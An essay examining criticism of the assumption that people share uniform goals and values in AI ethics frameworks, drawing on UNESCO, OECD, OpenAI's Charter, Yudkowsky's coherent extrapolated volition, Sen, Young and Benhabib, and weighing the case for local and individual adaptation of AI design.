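# The criticism of universal human assumptions in AI ethics, and the case for locally and individually adapted design

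## Where does AI ethics speak of humanity as if it were one?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, universities and charities have contributed to it, and many of them write about humanity as a single beneficiary, with "human values" and "human needs" that AI should respect. Critics object that this language hides differences between regions, groups and individuals, and that those differences often determine whether a system helps or harms. They want designers to adapt a system to the people and the place it will serve. Adapting it to a place's language, laws, norms and conditions is called localisation, and adapting it to one individual is called personalisation.

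Critics object to the uniformity assumption, the idea, stated or not, that people share the same relevant goals, needs and interests, so one set of requirements for AI serves everyone. This is easily confused with universalism, the view that at least some moral principles hold for people of every culture. A universalist can think torture is wrong everywhere and still expect a farming app for Kenya to differ from one for Denmark. Rejecting the uniformity assumption also does not require relativism, the view that moral principles hold only relative to a culture or standpoint. Ethical pluralism lies between universalism and relativism. It holds that people share some values but may legitimately rank, interpret and practise them differently.

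"Human needs" and "human values" are also less alike than they sound. Suppose a man with diabetes is at a holiday dinner at his aunt's house. He needs food, a need being what a person requires to live well. His interest, meaning what is good for him, lies in keeping his blood sugar steady. He values hospitality, in that he thinks it important not to refuse what a host has cooked. His preference, meaning what he chooses, is a large slice of syrup cake. His cousin, who is healthy and finds it tiresome when hosts press food on guests, has the same need, a different interest, a different value and quite possibly the same preference. A menu planner who looked only at what the two men chose would serve them both cake and miss the differences in their interests and values. Starting from the fact that all humans need food would give the planner little idea of what to cook.

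### Principle documents

An AI ethics framework is a published set of values and principles for the people who build, fund, use or regulate AI, often with recommended practices such as audits. Most frameworks have no legal force. One of the most influential is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, none of them African. The Recommendation was the first AI standard agreed between governments. It calls for "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" and for "human-centred values", but does not specify which people or whose values. Its 2019 preamble did warn that AI "may have disparate effects within, and between societies and economies". The current version, revised in 2024, includes diversity among the values to respect and asks for information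 about AI systems that is "appropriate to the context". This language is general, but it does not claim that people are alike. Governments and companies that follow the Recommendation still have to find out how AI's effects differ and what to do about it.

UNESCO, the United Nations' organisation for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership, and its 193 member states went further in both directions. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which they adopted in November 2021, aims to provide "a universal framework of values, principles and actions". In this framework, values are the motivating ideals, principles spell the values out, and policy actions put the principles into practice. For example, human dignity is a value, privacy is a principle that protects it, and officials can put that principle into practice by requiring an assessment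 of a system's effects on privacy.

Several of these layers allow for differences between people and groups. UNESCO says that AI should improve people's quality of life, but that the definition of "quality of life" should be "left open to individuals or groups", provided it violates nobody's rights or dignity. Fairness includes attention to the specific needs of different age groups, language groups and "cultural systems", and access to locally relevant content. Where two principles conflict, UNESCO prescribes assessing the particular context, within the limits of human rights. This position is close to ethical pluralism, and critics who cite only the word "universal" misread it.

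The wider literature is less uniform. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, grouped the contents of 84 AI ethics documents under 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. The reviewers saw a global convergence emerging around the first five, but found that issuers disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they covered and how to apply them. Some issuers used "justice" to mean the removal of bias, some used it to mean respect for diversity, and others a right to challenge a decision.

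The 84 documents varied in how they described who should benefit from AI. About a dozen, going by the reviewers' references, named "everyone" or "humanity". Others named "society", "all sentient creatures", or "as many people as possible", which implies that AI may leave some people out. Companies tended to write about their customers. Few issuers defined the benefit. Jobin and colleagues pointed out that the result of weighing risks and benefits depends on whose well-being counts. They wanted countries to harmonise their rules without sacrificing cultural and moral pluralism.

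The authorship was narrow. Issuers in the United States produced 20 of the documents and issuers in the United Kingdom 14, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The search may explain part of that gap, since the reviewers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes. But broader reviews found a similar gap. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (Roche, Wall and Lewis, 2022) cites an analysis of 200 guidelines in which regions such as South America, Africa and Oceania supplied less than 5% of the documents. Perspectives from the Global South were also largely absent from the paper's own, larger collection. Agreement among the documents is therefore weak evidence of agreement among the world's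 people, though narrow authorship does not make a principle wrong.

UNESCO's member states accepted this criticism, writing in their preamble that poorer countries' weak representation in the debate "raises concerns about neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism" and global fairness. The wording is almost identical to that of the 2019 review.

### Mission statements

Company statements are shorter and more clearly treat humanity as a single beneficiary. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, states in its 2018 Charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also writes, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

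A fiduciary must act in another's interest, as a trustee does for an heir. When there are several heirs, what benefits one may harm another. The Charter commits OpenAI to minimising conflicts of interest between its own staff and stakeholders and the broad benefit, but it has no such commitment about conflicts within humanity and doesn't mention culture, region or local conditions. It does promise broadly distributed benefits and oppose undue concentrations of power, and perhaps one should not expect more from a page of corporate purpose. Still, it comes nearer to the uniformity assumption than either of the intergovernmental texts, because it treats humanity as a client with a single interest.

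When OpenAI cut the mission statement in its official filings to one sentence in 2024, it kept the benefit to humanity and widened it to "all of humanity", as Willison (2026) found by comparing the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission but adds that "the world is diverse and people have different needs." He proposes giving users as much latitude as the company reasonably can while limiting harm. This addresses differences between individual users, but OpenAI decides how much latitude they get.

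### An idealised common will

Alignment means making an AI system act according to chosen goals, values or instructions. The choice of goals would matter enormously for a machine far more capable than any human, and some theorists have looked for goals that nobody has to dictate. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed deriving them from humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in another sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is what he would pick if he saw more clearly. The machine he proposes would model every living person and estimate what each would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It would then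 act where those wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Stopping something would take less consensus than steering humanity towards something specific. Where people's improved wishes diverge, the machine should leave options open. If those wishes prove too chaotic to work out, the attempt must fail "visibly and safely". Yudkowsky treated these rules as provisional and revised some of them within the same essay.

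The proposal depends on a prediction that people's improved selves would agree on enough, even if people want different things now. Critics of moral convergence reject this prediction. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the machine by definition to acting only to the extent that most people, so improved, would predictably want the same thing. Yudkowsky also acknowledged the danger to minorities. He called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he refused to block this outcome in advance because he thought programmers who did so would be imposing their own morality on everyone.

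He argued against giving each person their own wish because a collective process could later decide to hand matters over to individuals, whereas a machine built on individual wishes would permanently fix who counts as an individual and how those wishes interact. He comes closest to stating the uniformity assumption in his fallback, where he suggested that one might extrapolate from "an idealized generic human" if the wishes of actual people turned out badly.

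### Training on pooled judgements

Nobody has built that machine. Today's chatbots learn from a more limited set of human judgements, usually through a reward model. Developers show people a question with two answers written by a language model and ask which is better. After many thousands of these comparisons, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for the kind of answer people tended to pick. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

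Suppose a 25-year-old woman asks whether to take a job in a distant city although her parents want her at home. Of 100 raters, 65 prefer an answer that begins with her own plans and 35 prefer one that begins with her duties to her parents. A standard reward model learns to give the first answer a higher score. The gap between the scores reflects the size of the majority, but it does not record who preferred which answer, or why. The language model then learns to favour the first answer whoever is asking, including a woman who lives among people who would prefer the second.

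Using a single score treats people as alike, even if nobody in the process has claimed that they are and the developer believes firmly in cultural difference. Raters also supply only preferences, which are one of the four things in the dinner table example. Those preferences are usually about how an answer looks on a screen, and raters often give them on behalf of a user they will never meet, so they don't establish whether the answer serves that user's needs or interests. Developers now also use AI judges, which score answers against written principles. If the same principles apply to every answer, someone still has to choose them.

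### How the complaint took shape

Complaints that AI ethics appeals to a "we" that does not exist are nearly as old as the current wave of principles. In December 2017, the blog The Frailest Thing criticized a newspaper article about the society that "we" should decide to create, objecting that "this 'we' is rhetorical" because no community existed that could make the decision.

Six months later, Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology, made the point more sharply in *Tech ethics, who are they good for?* (2018). The short post replied to a slide about innovation and its unintended consequences in a well-known annual presentation on internet trends, and to Google's new principles for AI, both published that spring. It argued that both treated humanity as "a single, undifferentiated entity" and were "statements without a subject". Google had promised socially beneficial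 AI, and the post asked who would benefit. Google's Duplex system, which made telephone calls on a user's behalf, was good for people who hate making calls but less good for the people who answered, who might not know that the caller was a machine. The objection concerned power and the distribution of gains, and had little to do with culture. The post even allowed for a common good, and named the UN Sustainable Development Goals as the closest thing to a definition of it.

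In *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society’s classic mistakes*, published in MIT Technology Review, Gupta and Heath (2020) argued that "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" mean different things in different places, and that the risks of AI also differ by place. Their evidence was mostly about which regions were represented. The expert group for Unicef's project on AI and children had no members from the Middle East, Africa or Asia, and authors in East Asia, North America or Europe accounted for 86% of the papers at AI conferences in 2018. Their one case of actual harm was Myanmar, where Facebook was slow to act on misinformation that led to human rights abuses. An assessment that Facebook paid for attributed the delay partly to content rules that ignored the country's political and social realities. Because this case is about one company's moderation rules, it supports the worry about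 AI ethics guidelines only by analogy. Gupta and Heath still wanted common standards, and thought the AI community should agree on international definitions with more of the world taking part.

Later writers extended the argument from guidelines to the technology itself. In *Situating AI*, Arora and Natale (2025) argue that AI always exists in a specific cultural and social context, and that debates about humans and machines in general miss how people around the world actually deal with it. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, similarly objects that people mostly discuss generative AI in the singular. It also warns that critics who stop treating humanity as one block can slide into essentialism, treating the members of a culture or country as if they all shared its supposed typical traits.

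## What is the argument against assuming universal human goals, needs and interests?

Critics of universal assumptions seldom set their argument out step by step. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI ethics frameworks derive one set of requirements for AI and apply it to everyone.
2. People differ in ways that change which design serves them.
3. A single design therefore serves best the people who resemble the person its designers had in mind.
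4. That outcome fails the frameworks' own aim, which is to benefit everyone.

A universalist can accept all four steps, so the argument doesn't depend on relativism. It applies a standard that the frameworks' authors have already promised to meet. But it shows only that the frameworks fail to meet it. Many critics conclude from this that designers should adapt AI to regions, groups or individuals. That conclusion also requires the premise that adaptation is feasible and does less harm than the alternatives.

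### From shared requirements to a single design

The frameworks do broadly apply one set of requirements to everyone, as critics claim, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds because one requirement can lead to many designs. Suppose a regulator requires that people be able to understand why a system refused them a loan. A blind applicant in Lima needs a spoken explanation in Spanish, and a deaf applicant in Oslo may need one in Norwegian Sign Language. UNESCO allows for some of this variation by letting individuals and groups decide what "quality of life" means.

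The problem is that designers who don't ask who will use a product fill in the details of the requirement from their own experience. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train with a single reward model for all users.

*Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* (Gorichanaz, 2024) finds a similar problem in "humanity-centered design", a movement that asks designers to consider whole populations and ecosystems over the long term. Gorichanaz argues that the word "humanity" suggests one solution could work for all. Yet Don Norman, a leading advocate of the movement, also calls for local solutions, and Gorichanaz doubts that anyone can reconcile the two. That seems too pessimistic, since a designer can aim at everyone's good and use different designs to reach it. Gorichanaz's objection about participation is harder to answer. Norman wants communities to take part in design,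 but if the community is the whole world, somebody has to turn billions of viewpoints into a single product.

A more radical version of the criticism objects to the requirements themselves. Hamm (2025), in *Designing for Whom?*, argues that the ethics of technology assumes shared values, shared rationality and shared ends. Even in participatory design, he writes, marginalised communities are often asked to describe their worlds in terms the dominant one can understand. He wants to abandon frameworks rather than improve them. His short essay draws on anticolonial theorists and examines no particular AI system, so it is hard to tell what a designer who agreed with him would do, except that they would sometimes build nothing. His position also loses much of the four-step argument's persuasiveness, because a critic who rejects speaking for humanity has little reason to want the frameworks to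 succeed.

### Differences in what people need

The argument against assuming universal human goals, needs and interests depends on differences between people that change which designs work for them. Most differences don't matter to most designs. An accountant's eye colour, for example, doesn't affect which spreadsheet suits them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described an important group of differences that do matter in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), which asked what egalitarians should want people to have equal amounts of. He found that two of the leading answers look good mainly because they treat people as alike.

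Utilitarians want to maximise the total of everyone's utility, meaning happiness or satisfied desire. Sen imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as another man, a "pleasure-wizard". As an illustration, suppose they have 100 units of income to share, the disabled man's utility is the square root of his income *a*, and the other man's is twice the square root of his income *b*. The total is highest when one more unit would add the same amount to either man's utility. This happens when 1/(2√*a*) = 1/√*b*, which makes *b* four times *a*. The disabled man therefore gets 20 units and the pleasure-wizard gets 80, so the disabled man receives less income as well as getting less utility from any given amount. If the two men had the same utility function, the rule would have given them 50 each and nobody would have noticed a problem. Sen argues that the rule offers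 no protection when disability reduces utility in this way, though he does not say that it always does.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging people's advantages by their "primary goods", things that every rational person presumably wants, such as rights, liberties and income. On this measure, a disability gives a person no claim to anything extra. Amartya Sen objected that goods matter for what they do for people, and that people convert goods into useful abilities at very different rates. A man who uses a wheelchair, for example, needs different resources to get to a meeting than a man who walks. Needs also vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. Sen suggested looking instead at "basic capabilities", the ability to do basic things such as move about, get enough nourishment and take part in the life of the community.

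One of Sen's variations shows a problem with evaluating a product by asking users whether they like it. The disabled man might be cheerful by temperament, have low expectations, or believe he will be rewarded in the afterlife. He would then report as much satisfaction as anybody else, and a theory that counts only satisfaction would give him no claim to help, though Sen thinks he still needs to be able to move about. Similarly, a developer who relied on satisfaction scores would conclude that the product served him well.

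Sen's lecture strongly supports the claim that people differ in ways that matter to design. It gives much less support for denying common human needs, because he expects people everywhere to want to move about and eat enough. But he adds that any application of his idea must be "rather culture-dependent", especially in how much weight each capability gets. These views make him closer to an ethical pluralist than to a relativist.

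### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

Differences in values are more contested. A universalist may grant that the wheelchair user needs a ramp and still think moral disagreements come from mistakes that people would correct if they knew more and reasoned better. If so, it would make sense to design AI to follow the ethics everyone would accept on reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate humanity's wishes rests on a similar hope.

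In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, will arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They call it an axiom because they think a theory of AI safety can do without it, much as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry. They treat disagreement as permanent and derive four design principles from the question of how people who disagree can live together. Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity.

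Leibo and colleagues write that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Some cultures understand fairness as equal shares, and others as shares according to need, effort or rank. People also differ over what counts as a good argument. One community trusts repeatable experiments and another trusts scripture or the judgement of elders, so they may not agree on what would settle a dispute. Leibo and colleagues add that children absorb their culture's rules without learning which ones cooperation depends on and which are arbitrary, and that adults cannot reliably tell them apart either. They also worry about coercion, since anyone who claims to have found the correct ethics can call people irrational for rejecting it.

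Defenders of convergence can reply that their claim is about ideal conditions, which nobody has ever been in. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for the wrong box and a better-informed friend disagrees with him about which one to open, but they both want the diamond. Many moral disputes have this form. Two parents who quarrel over a vaccine may both want their child to live and differ only about what the vaccine does. One example from Leibo and colleagues, that Christians believe in a soul and Buddhists deny it, arguably supports convergence, because if there is a fact about souls, people who knew it would stop disagreeing about it.

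A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can also point to past disagreements. Educated people defended slavery for centuries, but hardly anyone does so in public now, partly because of arguments and the testimony of enslaved people. Geologists once disagreed about whether continents move, but that didn't mean the question had no answer. The proposal also doesn't need agreement on everything, because the machine would act only where people's improved wishes agreed.

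A commenter made a modest version of this defence in reply to *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a post by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. The commenter wrote that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone, for instance if we could save people dying of cancer. Miller answered that billions of people regard mortality as natural and good, and might think an AI that abolished ageing was evil. But he accepted that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault and assault as worse than theft.

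Disagreement today is weak evidence about whether people would converge under ideal conditions, because biased and poorly informed people are about as likely to disagree either way. A better test is whether disagreement shrinks as conditions improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks convergence is as likely as not, and expects disagreement to shrink with a probability of 0.7 if people would converge and 0.4 if they would not. If disagreement then fails to shrink, which had a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, this person's confidence in convergence should fall from a half to a third.

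Leibo and colleagues think the trend is against convergence and cite research on politically motivated reasoning, among other work. A defender of convergence can reply that schooling doesn't cure bias but ideal conditions would. That is fair, but if every failure to agree counts as proof that conditions were not ideal, convergence becomes true by definition and an AI developer can learn nothing from it. The historical evidence is mixed too. Arguments helped end slavery, but so did armies and legislatures, and later generations grew up being taught that it was wrong.

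Much of the remaining dispute is about whether reasoning can change a person's most basic priorities. Two sisters might know all the same facts about their father's dementia and still disagree about his care. One would give up her job to keep him at home, while the other would put her children first and find him a good nursing home. Careful thought might reveal a false belief or an inconsistency in either sister's thinking. If it reveals none, they will agree only if one ranking of priorities is more rational than the other, and philosophers have not settled whether that is so.

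Leibo and colleagues call the axiom "both optional and doubtful". They make a good case that it is optional but a weaker one that it is doubtful, and they sometimes overreach. They decline to assume convergence on any question, even those usually called factual, yet they also distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values.

The case against uniform design doesn't depend on whether human values would converge. A system released this year will serve people with the values they hold now. Even if everyone agreed on ethics, their needs would still differ, and Sen's disabled man would still need more than his neighbour to get across town. Denying convergence is mainly an objection to plans to aim a very powerful AI at humanity's idealised common will.

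### The person a design assumes

A single design can favour people like its designers. Designers could not favour such people if they had no idea who they themselves were or who would use their product, but two feminist philosophers explained why nobody reasons from that position.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg put reasoning from universal principles of justice at the top of a scale of moral development, and his fellow psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that the scale undervalued care for particular people. The Turkish-American philosopher Seyla Benhabib responded to this dispute in her 1985 essay *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* by distinguishing two ways of regarding another person. A generalised other is a rational being with the same rights and duties as oneself, considered apart from whatever makes them an individual. A concrete other is a person with a particular history,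 identity and emotional life. A doctor who sees a patient as a generalised other will ask for her informed consent, but the doctor has to see her as a concrete other to know that she wants her daughter in the room before she hears the diagnosis.

Benhabib argued that universalist theories need both viewpoints to pass their own test. In these theories, a person judges a rule by imagining being in someone else's place. In Rawls's version, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. But once the theorist has removed everything that distinguishes people, there is no longer another person whose place one could take. Finding out what a rule means to other people requires talking to them. Benhabib wanted to keep equal rights and an impartial moral point of view, but she thought theorists had defined that point of view too narrowly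 by leaving out needs and relationships as merely personal.

Iris Marion Young (2012), in *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico*, the Portuguese translation of a chapter from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, went further and rejected the ideal of impartiality. An impartial reasoner is supposed to stand back from the particular situation, feeling and any social position. Young thought that each step erases a difference, because the reasoner applies the same rules to every situation, treats desires and needs as irrelevant to moral judgement, and replaces many people's viewpoints with one that any rational person could adopt. She quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who proposed a thicker veil of ignorance than Rawls's and accepted that there would be, in effect, only one chooser behind it.

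Young also considered this kind of detachment impossible. People need some social context to give a moral question content, so when they try to remove that context, they fall back on their own assumptions and mistake them for facts about human nature. Where some groups have more power than others, people come to see the experience of the powerful as normal and everyone else's as a deviation. This can happen without anyone being selfish, simply because people misread or overlook what others need.

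Designers who treat their own circumstances as typical can exclude people without meaning to. Suppose a team of engineers, each with a private phone, requires users of a benefits website to log in with a code sent by text message. This is secure and easy for the engineers, but a woman whose household of four shares one phone can't apply without her husband's knowledge. The engineers would have described their typical user as "anyone with a phone". In *AI for real humans*, Drage makes a similar criticism of AI ethics, arguing that people have used the concept of "the human" to impose some people's values as universal. She asks for a richer and more inclusive idea of the human, which is a milder remedy than Hamm's.

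Young argued that people can understand one another to some extent, but that nobody can fully adopt the viewpoint of someone whose class, race or age has given them a different life. She was objecting to Susan Okin, who had reinterpreted Rawls as asking people to consider the view from every position in society. The same objection would apply to a designer who tried to imagine every kind of user in turn.

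Others have said that impartiality is worth aiming at even if nobody achieves it. Young answered that the ideal itself does harm, because it lets officials and managers decide for other people on the grounds that they have already taken everyone's interests into account. In *Recovering an Ideal*, Garrett (2014) tries to save impartiality by recasting it as democratic listening. This may not be far from Young's view, since she keeps the principle that all people have equal moral worth and wants every affected group to have a voice and a vote. It is hard to explain why every group should have them without appealing to some idea of treating people fairly.

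Young's mechanism is a tendency with exceptions. Designers can aim a single product at the people who have the most difficulty using it, as with captions for deaf viewers, which also help people watching television in a noisy bar. A single design can also suit nobody particularly well. Leibo and colleagues point out that developers who cannot tell whether a chatbot's user is in a quiet library or a lively casino choose defaults bland enough for the strictest setting. Casino users then get a dull chatbot, even if they closely resemble its designers. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular system favours people like its makers.

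A system that serves some groups better than others may still benefit everyone, depending on what "benefit" means. For example, a maths tutor might raise test scores by 10 points among pupils who speak its main language at home and by 2 points among the rest. Every pupil would gain, but the gap between the groups would grow by 8 points. This result is compatible with a literal reading of OpenAI's promise that its technology will benefit all of humanity, but not with UNESCO's conception of fairness, which includes the specific needs of different language groups. If the second group's scores fell by 2 points instead, the tutor would fail both standards. So the criticism that frameworks fail by their own standard holds only if some people end up worse off, or if the framework promised more than a gain for everybody.

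### From neglect to adaptation

Even if the critics are right that frameworks neglect differences between people, it doesn't follow that designers should adapt AI to each person. Adaptation must also be practical and better than the other options. A hospital that discovers its gowns fit badly, for example, still has to choose between measuring every patient, stocking five sizes and switching to a looser gown that ties at the side.

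Gorichanaz considers it intractable to involve all of humanity in a design and recommends small, piecemeal projects, which favours local adaptation. Adapting to individuals requires more information. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to have information about a user's region, social role and cultural practices, and even the time of day. They acknowledge that this means collecting personal data people usually keep private, and say it must come with strong privacy protections.

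Adaptation can also do harm when it works as intended. In *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference* (1990), another chapter of the same book, Young discusses a dilemma she takes from the legal scholar Martha Minow. Rules that ignore group differences often prolong a group's disadvantage, but rules that focus on the differences may bring back the old stigma. For example, a job-search assistant might learn that women in a certain town usually stop full-time work when they marry, and start showing engaged women part-time vacancies. It would have adapted accurately to local conditions, but made it harder for women there to keep working full-time.

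Young thought this danger was real, but still favoured acknowledging differences in politics, because people keep acting on them in daily life when the law ignores them. She supported special treatment in some cases, such as pregnancy rights for workers and bilingual education. However, she wanted oppressed groups to define for themselves what made them different, and she stressed that every group contains further differences of class, sex and race.

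Another option is to improve the common rules. Young describes reformers who would rewrite institutions until a person's group made no difference to how others treated them. She objects that these reformers still regard group difference as a liability. Her objection is weaker for software. A form that accepts names of any length, in any script, with or without a surname, will serve more people than twenty national versions, and it implies nothing about the worth of anyone's culture.

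Young's preferred remedy is to share power. In her discussion of impartiality, she concludes that just decisions require democratic structures in which all affected groups take part. Tailoring is a poor substitute for that. A company that profiles its users and then decides what suits each of them is much like the manager she criticised, who sees no need for discussion because he has already considered everyone's point of view. Her work therefore supports the criticism of uniform design much better than it supports personalisation.

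### Two farmers and one river

Whether adaptation does less harm than the alternatives depends heavily on how people differ. They may have the same need in different circumstances, rank the same values differently, or have conflicting interests. In an invented example, an AI adviser tells farmers along a river what to plant, when to irrigate and how much water to take. Nadia farms upstream on sandy soil, and Tomas farms downstream on clay.

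Both farmers need to keep their crops' roots moist. Sand drains quickly, so Nadia should give her plants a little water every day or two. Clay holds water, so Tomas should water more heavily and less often. If the adviser gave them both the same schedule, it would either dry out her crops or waterlog his. Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins (2022), who want developers to build AI around needs, distinguish a need from its "satisfiers", the things that can meet it in a given context. People can meet the need for nutrition with bread, pizza or rice. The two farms have the same need, and the satisfier is a watering schedule. Adapting the schedule helps both farmers and has no downside for either.

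Nadia and Tomas also both value a high income and protection against a bad year. Nadia is in debt and cannot afford a failed harvest, so she puts security first. Tomas has savings and is willing to risk a bad year for a higher income. The adviser can suggest drought-resistant sorghum to her and tomatoes to him, but it has to ask about their priorities because a soil sensor can't detect them. This works because each farmer has a separate field. If they owned one field together, they would have to choose one crop, and their priorities would conflict.

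Then, in a dry month, the river carries only 100 units of water. Nadia has been taking 60 and leaving 40 for Tomas. Her adviser finds dry patches she had missed and recommends that she take 80.

| | Nadia's water | Nadia's income | Tomas's water | Tomas's income | Joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 60 | 600 | 40 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Nadia follows her adviser | 80 | 640 | 20 | 220 | 860 |
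| Tomas gets better advice too | 80 | 640 | 20 | 250 | 890 |

Nadia gains 40 and Tomas loses 180. The adviser serves Nadia better than before, and the more closely it attends to her fields, the more water it will find a use for. An equally good adviser for Tomas would reduce his loss by 30, but he would still lose 150 because advice can't replace water that never reaches his farm.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects. Their example of direct alignment without social alignment is a social media algorithm that keeps users engaged but increases political polarisation. Nadia's adviser likewise does what its operator wants but harms others. Korinek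 and Balwit argue that solving this kind of problem generally takes outside intervention, through social norms, laws or markets, because the operator has no reason to act differently.

Such conflicts are common even within a household. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* describes a domestic robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and cannot please all of them. One of Miller's commenters thought everyday systems could serve whoever bought them, and that only a world-changing AI had to reflect human values broadly. The river example contradicts this, because an ordinary farming tool can ruin a neighbour's harvest.

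The developer could tell the adviser to maximise the farmers' joint income. With these numbers, it would return to the 60–40 split. But Sen's objection to maximising a total applies here too. If Nadia grew a crop that earned far more from every unit of water, the total might be highest when Tomas got almost none. An equal split would avoid that result but ignore the difference between sand and clay. The farmers need a rule about who is entitled to how much, and if Young is right, both should have a say in making it. Once they have one, the adviser can help each farmer get the most from their share. If better timing saves 10 of Nadia's 60 units, that water could flow down to Tomas, as long as the rule stops her from using it to plant another field.

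## Do shared human needs and rights answer the criticism?

Universalists think that people everywhere share some standards for judging what is fair, and that critics of AI ethics underrate them. Nadia and Tomas, for example, need a rule for sharing their river, and neither will keep to it for long unless both can see that it is fair. Everyone needs food, sleep and protection from violence, and no infant survives without somebody's care. People seem to share social needs too. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm, cites research in several countries that found social connection and childhood experiences mattered across those countries. The research also found that the trade-offs between different parts of a good life depended on context.

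AI also threatens people in similar ways across countries. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) notes that different groups suffer discrimination in different countries, but that AI may reproduce or worsen it in all of them. For *Global AI Ethics*, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) and their team reviewed more than 800 academic works in over a dozen languages. American researchers had found that AI tends to deepen social divides, and the review suggested that this happens worldwide, with poorer countries more exposed. The evidence was indirect, because hardly anyone had studied AI's social effects systematically and the team also relied on research about mobile phones, social media and surveillance cameras. Still, if the pattern is global, developers everywhere have the same duty to check for it. They need local knowledge to do so, since a bias test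 built around American racial categories would miss discrimination by caste.

Universalists also argue that nobody can criticise a local abuse without common standards. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a mobile app from Saudi Arabia, where women at the time needed a male guardian's signed consent to travel abroad. The government designed the app to replace the paper consent slip, and it sent male relatives text messages about women's movements. The app used little or no AI, but it was well adapted to local law. The journalist Safa Alahmad objected that the state would now "snitch and tell my 'guardian'" whenever she left the country. If morality were only local custom, an official could reply that the app complied with it. A universalist can say that women are entitled to travel as freely as men, wherever they live.

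In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Wong (2020) describes two ways "malignant actors" can use culture to avoid ethical demands on AI. They can claim that the local culture does not hold a value such as privacy, or that it holds a competing value, such as a belief in state intervention. Officials can also use culture to blame victims. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a cholera epidemic in an indigenous community in Venezuela, where the health ministry responded inadequately to the highly treatable disease and officials then blamed the deaths on "indigenous culture".

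The argument about criticism is slightly overstated. A Saudi woman could still criticize the guardianship rule from within her own tradition by arguing that it misreads Islam, and a foreigner could condemn it by foreign standards. But the foreigner can't say that the official is mistaken, rather than just different, unless some standard applies to them both.

### How much people share

Hans Küng, a Swiss Catholic theologian, thought the world's religions already agreed on enough to support a global ethic. He was the main drafter of the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993), which claims to record "a minimal fundamental consensus" and invites non-religious people to join it. The declaration demands that everyone be treated humanely and endorses the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. It derives directives from these principles,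 such as not killing and not stealing. It admits that religions differ seriously about right and wrong, but says this should not stop them from proclaiming what they have in common.

Some of the agreement is only verbal. The declaration forbids "any kind of sexual immorality", which a conservative bishop and a liberal Quaker could both sign with very different conduct in mind. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Meeting of World Religions Leads to Ethics Rules* that delegates endorsed the text as individuals, so their signatures are also limited evidence of a worldwide consensus. Even the Golden Rule can lead people to assume that others are like them. An aunt who would hate to leave a dinner without dessert might give her diabetic nephew a large slice of cake. A defender of the rule would say that she applied it too literally, and that because she would want a host to ask about her health,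 she should ask about his.

Human rights are more specific than shared needs, and they are backed by treaties and courts. Chatham House (2023), a British policy institute, calls them an existing and flexible baseline that most AI governance initiatives have overlooked. Coeckelbergh draws on Wong's work to explain why they are difficult to rely on. Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, people interpret the same right in conflicting ways, and cultures that put the community first may not consider individual rights especially important. Governments that see the rules as a new form of colonialism may also refuse to enforce them.

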